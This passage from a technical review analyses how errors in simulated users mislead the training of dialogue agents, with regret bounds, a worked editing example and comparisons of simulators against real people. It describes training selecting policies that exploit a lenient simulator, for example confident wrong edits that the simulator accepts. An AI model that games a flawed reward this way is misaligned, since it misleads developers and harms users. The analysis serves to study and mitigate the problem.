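An upper bound gives the most damage that simulator errors could do, but they may do none. The same error might have no effect on the agent's score, or it might make the simulator harder to satisfy than real people. Errors can also be corrected during the conversation. If a simulated user misunderstands a question, the agent can ask again, and the conversation may end up where it would have gone anyway. The proofs assume that no such repairs happen, so every difference persists.

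In practice, $\delta_t$ can also be large for a good user model. If researchers treat every wording of the same opinion as a separate reaction, the distance could be close to its maximum of 2, making the bound useless. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes a similar point with the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it is perfect for training if the static never affects the reward. In dialogue, spelling mistakes may be similarly irrelevant, unless they cause the agent to misread the request.

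The theory would be more useful if researchers measured how simulated and real users differ in the reactions that matter to the task, such as accepting, objecting, answering and leaving. Even then, a simulator with a smaller average error won't necessarily train a better agent, since its remaining errors may change which policy scores highest.

### Why training picks overrated policies

The simulator bound applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training instead searches for the policy with the highest simulated score, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

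Suppose that 100 policies would all score 0.70 with real users. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.83. Choosing the policy with that estimate does no harm beyond creating an unrealistic expectation, because the policies are equally good. If they differ in quality, though, choosing the highest estimate can favor a worse policy whose score was overestimated more.

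To limit the loss, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for real users and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that training produces. The loss from choosing the wrong one, called regret, can be split into three parts by adding and subtracting simulated scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) ={}& [J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)] \\
&+ [J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sim}}(\hat{\pi})] \\
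&+ [J_{\text{sim}}(\hat{\pi}) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi})]
\end{aligned}$$

Let $G$ be the largest difference between simulated and real scores for any policy under consideration. The first and third parts are then at most $G$ each. The second part can't be positive if training has found the best policy in simulation. Lobel and Parr therefore get a limit of $2G$. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) allows for imperfect training, in which the policy falls short of the best simulated score by up to $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$:

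$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \le 2G + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

If $G$ is 1.5, as in the five-turn example, even perfect training could lose up to 3 of the 5 possible points. For ten turns, $G$ is 5.5 and the limit is 11 points, which rules out nothing because only 10 points are possible.

Longer training reduces $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ in the inequality, but it may not help overall because it can also reach more unusual policies, which $G$ has to cover as well. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* points out that keeping policies away from situations where the simulator is badly wrong can reduce the relevant error. This is a good reason to stop early or penalise large changes to the agent, even if the simulated score is still rising.

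### Asking or asserting

A hypothetical example shows how a simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies. An agent edits a document for a user and receives a reward of 1 if the user accepts the edit. Policy A asks a question first and gets the edit right 80% of the time, but the extra turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Policy B makes a confident edit immediately and gets it right 50% of the time. Real and simulated users both accept 95% of correct edits. Real users accept 10% of wrong edits, while the simulator, like the compliant one described earlier, accepts 90%.

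| Policy | Score with the simulator | Score with real users |
|---|---|---|
| A, ask first | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.84 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.1 = 0.68 |
| B, assert at once | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525 |

B scores higher than A in simulation but lower with people, so training to the highest simulated score produces the worse agent. The simulator overrates A by 0.16 and B by 0.40 because B makes more of the mistakes that the simulator doesn't penalize. If it overrated both by the same amount, it would rank them in the same order as people do.

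Choosing B gives a regret of 0.155 with real users, far less than the 0.80 that the regret inequality allows when $G$ is 0.40. The simulator can also be quite unrealistic without doing harm. If it accepted 60% of wrong edits, six times the real rate, A would still score higher than B, by 0.78 to 0.775. B scores higher only when the simulator accepts more than about 62% of them. A small improvement in realism may therefore change which policy the agent learns or have no effect.

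An outside judge that checks the edit would score A at 0.70 and B at 0.50, regardless of the simulated user's response. This corrects the choice between the two policies, but the agent still needs practice handling objections. Real users reject a wrong edit in 45% of B's conversations, while the simulated user does so in only 5%. If the simulated user accepts a wrong edit and ends the conversation, the judge can mark the edit as wrong, but the agent never has to repair it.

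### When the agent leaves the user model's data

The same example shows why a user simulator can look accurate before training and inaccurate afterwards. The simulator's distance from real users is 1.6 after a wrong edit and 0 after a correct one. If the recorded assistant made wrong edits only 5% of the time, the average distance in those conversations is 0.08, and the simulator looks very accurate. The average is 0.32 in A's conversations and 0.80 in B's. The simulator hasn't changed, but B makes wrong edits ten times as often as the recorded assistant did.

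Dann and colleagues formalise this with a coverage constant, $\kappa$, which limits how much more often a policy can reach any situation than it occurs in the data. If $d_\pi$ is how often a policy reaches each combination of history and reply, and $d_{\text{data}}$ is how often the data contains it, then

$$d_\pi(H, y) \le \kappa\, d_{\text{data}}(H, y)$$

Their bound on the difference between simulated and real scores is proportional to $\kappa$ times the simulator's average error on the data. For policy B, $\kappa$ is 10. If the records contained no wrong edits, no finite $\kappa$ would work and the guarantee would not apply.

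This is a problem for role-swapped fine-tuning, which rewards accurate prediction averaged over recorded messages. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to reach repeatedly. A user model's perplexity wouldn't reveal this failure, because a rare situation contributes little to the average. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the simulation lemma that uses average error on the data. This version needs a separate term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data.

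Tennenholtz and colleagues measured the effect with shopping assistants. They trained user models on people's conversations with nine assistants, then tested them with four held-out assistants, one of which gave extremely brief replies. People wrote an average of 11.7 words per turn to that assistant, but a standard user model, conditioned on a label for the whole conversation, wrote 25.4. The model also expressed negative sentiment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 11.9% for people. Some of this error came from the labels, which depend on how the original nine assistants behaved. A user model that instead updated the user's state at each turn wrote 14.1 words per turn, but still expressed negative sentiment in 18.2% of cases.

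Simulated conversations also varied more from one another than human ones did, and the gap grew with length. With the standard model, the variance in the total number of words that users wrote was 1.76 times the human variance in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those with six turns or more. With the turn-by-turn model, it was 1.14 and 1.44 times the human variance. This fits a theorem in the same paper about simulators conditioned on labels assigned after the fact. Correcting such a simulator for a new agent requires weighting each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely its user messages would be with real users. If each turn adds at least a fixed amount of relative variance, $\eta$, the variance of these weights after $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.61 after five turns and 1.59 after ten.

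Tennenholtz and colleagues got closest to human behaviour by also giving the user model the new assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The user model then wrote 11.8 words per turn. This method would be harder to use during reinforcement learning, which changes the agent's parameters while its prompt may stay the same. When an agent's prompt isn't available, they suggest summarising its observed behaviour in a short "policy card", which developers could perhaps update during training.

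### Short rollouts from real conversations

Suh and colleagues propose three remedies: shorter simulations, user models that indicate when they are uncertain, and new human data. The case for shorter simulations comes from *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which analyses rollouts that branch off from situations recorded in the real environment. If a rollout has $k$ simulated steps, the simulator's error enters the bound as

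$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_m$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the error per step and $\gamma$ is the discount. Halving the number of simulated steps halves this term. Other terms depend on how much the policy has changed since the recordings, and part of that error remains however short the rollout is.

Wang and colleagues' two recurrences can be combined to show the same compromise in dialogue. Suppose the first $b$ turns come from a record and the rest are simulated. The distance between these conversations and the agent's own conversations with real users is at most

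$$\sum_{t=1}^{b} \varepsilon_t + \sum_{t=b+1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Using a recorded turn instead of a simulated one removes the simulator's error for that turn but adds the difference between the new agent and the old assistant in the recording. With a simulator error of 0.1 per turn, the upper limit on the distance after five simulated turns is 0.5. If the first three turns are recorded and the agents differ by 0.05 per turn, the limit falls to 0.35. If they differ by 0.3 per turn, it rises to 1.1. Recorded turns should therefore help most early in training, and they become less representative as the agent changes.

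Short rollouts also leave out later rewards. Suppose a question lowers reward by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.3 three turns later. An agent that practises for two turns sees only the loss, so it learns not to ask. With four turns it would learn that the question is worth 0.2 overall, but at 0.1 error per turn, the bound on the simulator's error in total reward rises from 0.3 to 1.0. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds the same trade-off in branched rollouts, which greatly reduce the error in total reward but, in the extreme case, make the agent consider only its immediate reward.

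There is probably no single best length. A correction to one sentence may need only one simulated reaction, while a question about the purpose of a whole report may not prove useful until the draft is finished. Developers could choose the length by how long an action's useful consequences usually take to appear, then check whether the simulator is still believable at that length.

### Knowing when the simulator is unreliable

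*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) makes this choice automatically by estimating where the learned model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to that estimate. A dialogue version could train several user models and end the simulation when they predict different user reactions. Developers could also subtract a penalty from the reward in uncertain situations. In the editing example, a penalty of more than 0.085 on B alone would make A win in simulation.

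The weakness is that models can agree and all be wrong. Several user models fine-tuned from the same assistant may share its tendency to accept bad edits, especially if their training data contains few examples of people rejecting such edits. Disagreement is also ambiguous in dialogue. Some users like a joke that others find irritating, so an accurate simulator should produce both reactions. Developers need to measure the models' uncertainty about the situation separately from the variation among people.

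A penalty for uncertainty can also make the agent too conservative. It can discourage a new way of explaining a difficult idea because the user model's training data has nothing like it, even if real people would like the explanation. The penalty still helps the agent avoid situations that the data obviously doesn't cover, but it can't show how users would respond in them.

### New conversations with people

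Retraining the user model on new conversations between people and the current agent addresses the gaps directly. The new data covers situations this agent creates, which lowers $\kappa$, and can correct errors that all the user models share. Wang and colleagues cite an analogous 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, in which letting an expert correct a learner's own behaviour reduces error growth from quadratic to linear.

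Dann and colleagues go further by searching for the most useful conversations to collect. They train a second policy whose reward at each step is the simulator's error, so it learns to reach situations where the simulator is most wrong. They prove that, for every policy considered, the difference between simulated and real scores is at most a constant times the highest total reward this second policy can earn. Alternating between this search and retraining converges under their assumptions. In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

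The method is harder to apply to dialogue because calculating the error requires knowing how real users would respond. A search could automatically suggest conversations where the simulator may be wrong, but people would still have to take part in them. Each round of retraining also changes the agent, so collecting human responses once won't be enough.

Even so, a large error in the simulator can be cheap to find. Policy B makes about 50 wrong edits in 100 conversations. The simulator would accept about 45 of them and real users about 5, a difference so large that a statistical test is hardly necessary. At the pay estimated earlier for training with people instead of a simulator, 100 conversations would cost about $160. Errors that appear once in a thousand conversations would cost far more to find, but errors that an agent has learned to exploit should be common in its own conversations.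 Occasional human data therefore has the strongest theoretical case of the three remedies. Short rollouts and uncertainty estimates help limit the damage between collections.

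## Direct comparisons of simulated and real users

The theory shows how much damage a simulator's errors could do, but measuring those errors takes experiments. The cleanest design keeps the agent and the tasks the same and replaces the simulator with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. The agent has to follow company policies and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

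Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, a role normally played by a language model. They collected three conversations per task and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

### How the fidelity score works

The researchers give each simulator an overall score from 0 to 100, called the User-Sim Index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.9 when the researchers compared three groups of participants with one another, which is the practical ceiling because groups of people also differ.

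The index averages six parts. Four cover behaviour, which a program counts with word lists and text patterns. If the simulator shows behaviour $m$ at rate $M_m$ and people show it at rate $H_m$, the score for that behaviour is

$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 48 points. The fifth part uses expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The program groups the tasks into bins by difficulty and calculates

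$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat{p}$ is the success rate. The sixth part measures how closely a model's answers to a satisfaction survey match those of the person who had the conversation.

| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best of the 31 on this part |
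|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information disclosure | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Task success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 93.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 17-point difference between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from style and survey ratings, so a simulator could close most of the gap without becoming any harder for an agent to serve.

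The formula also heavily penalises simulators for missing rare behaviours. A simulator that never asks for clarification gets 0 points for that behaviour, even if people ask in only 0.8% of messages. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that made every customer moderately polite could match a population of very polite and very curt people.

The calibration figures call for some caution because an appendix to the paper lists different calibration errors. Those errors change the score for people only from 92.9 to 92.7, but for a few simulators the two sets of errors differ greatly. GPT-4o-mini's error, for example, is 0.38 in one place and 0.12 in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks first with either set.

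More capable assistants weren't reliably better at playing users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. OpenAI's models were the exception, with scores that tended to rise with capability.

### Style

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Differences like this make simulated users easy to detect. In Meshi and colleagues' shopping study, a simple classifier using only single words and word pairs separated human from simulated conversations with 92% accuracy, and a fine-tuned language model reached 99%.

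Most of these differences probably matter little for training, since an agent that can change an order for a customer who says "please" can also do it for one who doesn't. But wording can matter when the agent has trouble understanding it, and one study suggests that agents sometimes do.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 of the Black participants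 were in that age group. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated success rates also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The study doesn't identify which features of the messages caused the agent to fail. If dialect was the cause, though, an agent trained with a simulator that writes only standard English gets no practice with the dialect of the customers it serves worst.

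### Information disclosure

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. The person typed just the name and ZIP code, answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was, and took eight turns. (The agent's first attempt to look up the account also failed.)

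User models trained on human messages can also put too much information in each message. UserLM included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people included 2.6. It scored only 61.7 on the index and sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. It may have done worse here than in the earlier results, which were good, because it was trained on short, vague goals. τ-bench instructions are long and detailed, and a model with 8 billion parameters may simply copy them.

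Of the differences in these studies, this one seems most likely to change what an agent learns. When customers supply everything in their first message, the agent has no reason to ask questions, much as if it had been given the hidden goal at the start.

### Patience

Meshi and colleagues tested users' patience with a bad shopping assistant, which misread keywords, went on about irrelevant trivia and searched with only part of each product's description. The 897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations and were not told that about a fifth of their shopping tasks went to the bad assistant. They reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38). They also accepted 10.8% fewer of its recommendations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

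The researchers then gave both assistants to three simulators, all built on Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator remained unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, even though it had been instructed to quit if it became too annoyed. The other two used human conversations, one by receiving three similar conversations as examples at every turn and the other through fine-tuning. With the bad assistant, both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, even when their data came only from conversations with the good assistant.

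An LLM judge estimated the simulators' frustration. On human conversations, the same judge overestimated the difference between the two assistants, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

A simulated user's patience could easily affect training. A real shopper might leave after an assistant's second useless suggestion. If a patient simulated shopper stays through three useless suggestions and buys after the fourth, a reward for the sale would reinforce all four replies.

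### Reactions to errors

People and simulators also respond differently when something goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. But Zhou and colleagues counted switches in all messages, not only those after errors, so these figures don't specifically measure how customers react to mistakes.

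Like the simulated user who accepts a wrong edit, a customer who politely moves on gives the agent no practice in repairing its mistakes.

Simulated users can be too alert to an agent's mistakes, as well as too forgiving of them. *MIMESIS* describes a conversation in which an assistant corrected an English learner's sentences but gave explanations that didn't match the corrections. The real learner thanked it and carried on chatting. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the learner, all three challenged the explanation. This is a single example, but it suggests that an agent trained with simulated users who catch its factual errors may come to rely on being corrected, when many real users would just believe it.

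### Instructions to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user, GPT-5-mini, behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested this on 50 tasks.

| Behaviour | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
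| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Politeness and disclosure moved towards the human figures, but uncertainty rose from about the human rate to twice that. Emotion fell by half despite the instruction to show it, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This small test of one prompt shows that correcting one behaviour can worsen another, but it doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

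In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models take hand-written behavioural instructions to unnatural extremes, which vary greatly from one model to another. They call this "Directive Amplification". Without such instructions, the simulators matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time. Instead of writing instructions by hand, they extracted 7,275 behavioural profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations in WildChat. Profiles don't make simulators match real users in every respect. When *MIMESIS* tested newer models on the RealUserSim benchmark, GPT-5.5 matched the real user's persona in 99.3% of cases but the pacing of the conversation in only 49.6%.

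Trained simulators can also exaggerate a customer's traits. One τ-bench customer is reluctant to share information unless it's absolutely necessary. The human playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then provided them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 provided identifying details straight away. The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator kept refusing to provide them and eventually asked for a transfer, so the agent could never complete the order. An agent trained on many simulated customers like this might learn to give up as soon as someone hesitates.

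### Satisfaction

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to fill in a survey about the agent, then had language models answer the same questions about the same conversations. They examined GPT-5.1's answers most closely. It overrated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale and overall performance by 18%. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

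The study doesn't establish why the ratings were too positive. One plausible reason is that GPT-5.1 rated a fluent transcript without having had to wait for answers or retype a booking number. It may also have rated the assistant's style as natural because its own writing is similar. The interface could have contributed too, since it showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and some participants complained that this made the agent's replies look verbose.

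People reading a transcript judge a shopper's satisfaction about as poorly as an LLM does. Meshi and colleagues compared shoppers' own satisfaction ratings with those of outside observers, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement with the shoppers was 0.165 for an LLM judge and 0.155 for human observers. The judge and the human observers agreed far more with each other (0.579), which suggests that the transcripts missed much of what shoppers felt.

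This affects training only if satisfaction is part of the reward. Checking the database avoids the problem, but it also misses a lot. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. Participants can also be wrong, since a customer can be satisfied because they haven't noticed that the agent ordered the wrong lamp.

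### How hard the task becomes

Together, these differences change how often the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, acting as the agent, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose models simulating users made the task easier than people did. The four specialised user simulators made it harder, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

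*MIMESIS* reports a larger difference with newer models. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when frontier models played the customer, compared with 63.6% with real users. When two small pretrained Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, played the customer, the success rates were 47.6% and 48.7%. With every purpose-built simulator, the rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

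However, the human result of 63.6% is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2, and *MIMESIS* describes no new human study. The human figure therefore probably comes from GPT-5.2 and the simulated figures from GPT-5.5, although the paper presents the agent as fixed. If people would have succeeded more often with GPT-5.5, frontier simulators raise the success rate by less than the reported 19 to 21 points, and small models lower it by more than the reported 15 or 16. The 14-point difference in Zhou and colleagues' study is safer evidence, because people and simulators used the same agent.

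Even the smaller difference could weaken training, because more GRPO groups would consist entirely of successes and give no training signal. If every attempt has an 84% chance of success, all five rollouts in a group will succeed about 42% of the time, compared with about 10% if the chance is 63.6%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but a simulator that is too easy wastes computation as well as teaching the wrong habits.

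An accurate average can also hide errors on particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as both agent and user five times per task, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection set the simulated average at 50%, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with people in the United States. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

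Chance may explain part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time, and the researchers picked these tasks because the agent had failed them every time. The second result is harder to explain by chance. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 shop tasks with the same simulator, so if the 60% was partly bad luck, further runs should on average have raised it.

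The same agent's success rate over those 115 tasks also varied with the choice of simulator, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Where simulators agree with people

The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine AI assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents. They then had GPT-4o simulate the workers, had an LLM judge rate the simulated conversations, and checked whether those ratings ranked the assistants as the workers had.

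With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a detailed user profile raised these to 0.77 and 0.70, a good result for comparing assistants, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. For mathematics, the most useful details were about how the user interacted, such as message length and willingness to ask for clarification. For documents, the full profile worked best, including the user's background and preferences.

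It is less clear that the result would carry over to new users. The researchers extracted each profile from the conversation they were about to simulate, so the simulator knew which concepts that student had struggled with and roughly how long the student's messages were. A training program has no such record for a conversation that hasn't happened. The correlations also cover 27 groups of conversations, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type, so errors about individual users average out.

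Those individual differences are large. When two workers used the same assistant on the same mathematics problem, they rated it differently 85% of the time, and in 35% of pairs only one reached the right answer. A simulator that always produced the typical reaction would miss much of this variation, even if it ranked the assistants perfectly.

### Whether the participants count as real users

Nearly all the people in these studies were paid, and many were given a problem that wasn't their own, which could bias the results in either direction. Paid participants have a reason to finish a task that a frustrated customer might abandon, so the studies may underestimate how impatient real users are. Participants also had the customer's details in front of them, while a real customer may have to search for an order number. But participants had no stake in the result and may have misread their instructions.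 τ-bench would then record a failure that wasn't the agent's fault, making people seem harder to serve than real customers are.

Screening adds another bias. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject the oddest conversations, the remaining participants would look more orderly than people really are. These participants also all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language.

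The other designs reduce some of these problems. Dou and colleagues let workers choose a problem or topic that interested them. Meshi and colleagues asked participants to shop as if for themselves, but warned them that the assistant was an experimental prototype, which may have made them more forgiving. *RealUserSim* uses conversations from people with their own reasons for writing, but nobody controlled which tasks they brought. Paid participants are still much better evidence than another language model, particularly about how people phrase messages and reveal information, though they are weaker evidence about anger, urgency and giving up.

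### Resemblance and usefulness for training

None of these comparisons trained an agent on the simulators it scored and then tested that agent with people, so they don't show that a simulator with a high fidelity score trains a better agent. Two simulators can also have nearly the same total score but differ in ways that would probably change what an agent learns from them. On a five-part version of the index without the survey, the MIMESIS simulator scored 80.2 and another user model, Osim-8B, scored 80.4. Osim-8B was closer to people in style, but its calibration error was 0.135, about twice the MIMESIS simulator's 0.069.

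Meshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bernard and Balog, which found that the simulator most similar to people isn't necessarily the best at predicting how well a system will perform. Similarity may be an even weaker guide to a simulator's usefulness in training than in evaluation. A simulator that objects more often than people do is less realistic, but it gives the agent more practice in handling objections. A perfectly realistic one might use most of its rollouts for routine requests that the agent can already handle.

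Meshi and colleagues consider it an open question how realistic simulated users need to be for training. They propose training shopping assistants from scratch with different simulators and measuring how well the assistants perform in the real world.

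## Training experiments tested on people

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues published an experiment close to the one Meshi and colleagues propose, but with a general chat assistant instead of a shopping assistant. They trained copies of one agent with different user simulators, kept everything else the same, and asked people to choose between the resulting agents.

The agent started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. In the main comparison, all the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Two judge models scored each finished conversation for helpfulness, and GRPO training continued until the scores levelled off. The prompted simulator came in three versions: one that wrote every user message, one that began with real opening messages, and one that also had random personalities. The last simulator, the user model trained on WildChat, also began with real opening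 messages.

The human test compared three agents: one untrained, one trained with the basic prompted simulator, and one trained with the user model. Each of the 283 participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, on a topic they picked from a list. They first answered a few preparatory questions, such as who the audience was. Then they talked with two anonymous agents for at least five turns, with the agents' replies shown side by side. On every turn, participants picked the better reply, explained why in at least 12 words, and continued from that reply.

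At least 90 people compared each pair of agents, which gave at least 450 choices per pair. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ choices, the win rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{n}$$

| Comparison | Win rate of the first agent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| User model against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| User model against prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

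Training with the prompted simulator had no measurable effect in tests with people, although the interval does not rule out a small benefit. Training with the user model clearly helped. The win rate of 58.1%, or about 16 more wins than losses per 100 choices, is a moderate improvement.

These intervals cover the variation between participants but not between training runs, since Suh and colleagues trained only one agent of this size with each simulator. The prompted simulator in the human test was also the weakest of the three. It made up its opening messages, while the user model started from real ones, so the human results can't separate the benefit of real openings from the benefit of a user model that learned how people reply.

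### Choosing one reply at a time

In their explanations, participants often described the agent trained with the user model as personal and attentive to context, but some found its writing too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the thorough, well-structured drafts of the agent trained with the prompted simulator, but many found them stiff and too full of bullet points. The untrained agent was concise, which suited short pieces, though it sometimes lost track of earlier details.

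Choosing between replies is a sensible way to measure which agent's replies people prefer, but it partly hides the benefits of planning ahead. If one agent asks a good question and the participant picks it, the answer enters both agents' history, so the agent that didn't ask can use it too. If the participant prefers the other agent's immediate draft, the question goes unanswered and can't improve later replies. Both agents also continue a conversation that they both helped to write, whereas in ordinary use each would build only on its own earlier replies.

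The design may therefore understate the differences that develop over a conversation. Even so, the agent trained with the user model had a win rate above 50% on every turn, and the rate tended to rise in later turns. This trend is only suggestive, because each pair had only about 90 choices per turn. Five turns is also short for a serious piece of writing, and the choices don't measure the quality of the finished document.

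### Which changes to the simulator helped

WildBench allows a finer comparison because it needs no participants. Each of its 1,024 recorded conversations has its own checklist for the agent's final reply, with an average of 11.4 items, such as whether every tweet is within a length limit. Three judge models not used in training voted on whether each reply satisfied each item. The agent whose reply satisfies more items wins the comparison.

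| Training | Win rate against the untrained agent | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 51.1% |
| Prompted simulator | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted, real openings and personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, with a newer 32B simulator | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| User model, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| User model, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| User model, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |
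| Single-turn training, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

Real openings account for most of the improvement among the prompted simulators of the same size. The agent trained with personalities won 51.0% of comparisons against the agent trained with real openings alone, so there was no clear difference between them. The agent trained with the 14B user model beat the agent trained with personalities in 58.5% of comparisons. Both agents had practised with real openings, so this result is better evidence than the human test that the simulated user's later replies matter.

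Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger model improves a user model but not a prompted simulator. The evidence for the second part is a little weaker than they suggest. They replaced the 14B prompted simulator with Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and neither produced a clearly better agent. But when they compared the two Qwen3 versions, the agent trained with the larger one won 53.3% of the time (interval 50.6% to 56.0%), so size may have a small benefit.

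With user models, most of the improvement came from the last increase in size. The agent trained with the 14B user model was about even with the one trained with the 7B model (51.9%), while the agent trained with the 32B model beat the 14B model's agent in 56.8% of comparisons. Perplexity unexpectedly showed the opposite pattern, falling by 0.63 from 7B to 14B but by only 0.21 from 14B to 32B. Either perplexity is a poor guide to a user model's value in training, or chance differences between single training runs are large enough to obscure the relationship.

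Other measures of realism also varied in how well they matched the ranking of the trained agents. The researchers had each simulator continue real conversations and compared its messages with what the person had written. The simulators' similarity to people in meaning, message length and when they ended the conversation roughly matched the ranking, but similarity in average word length and capitalisation did not. With so few simulators, some of these matches could be due to chance.

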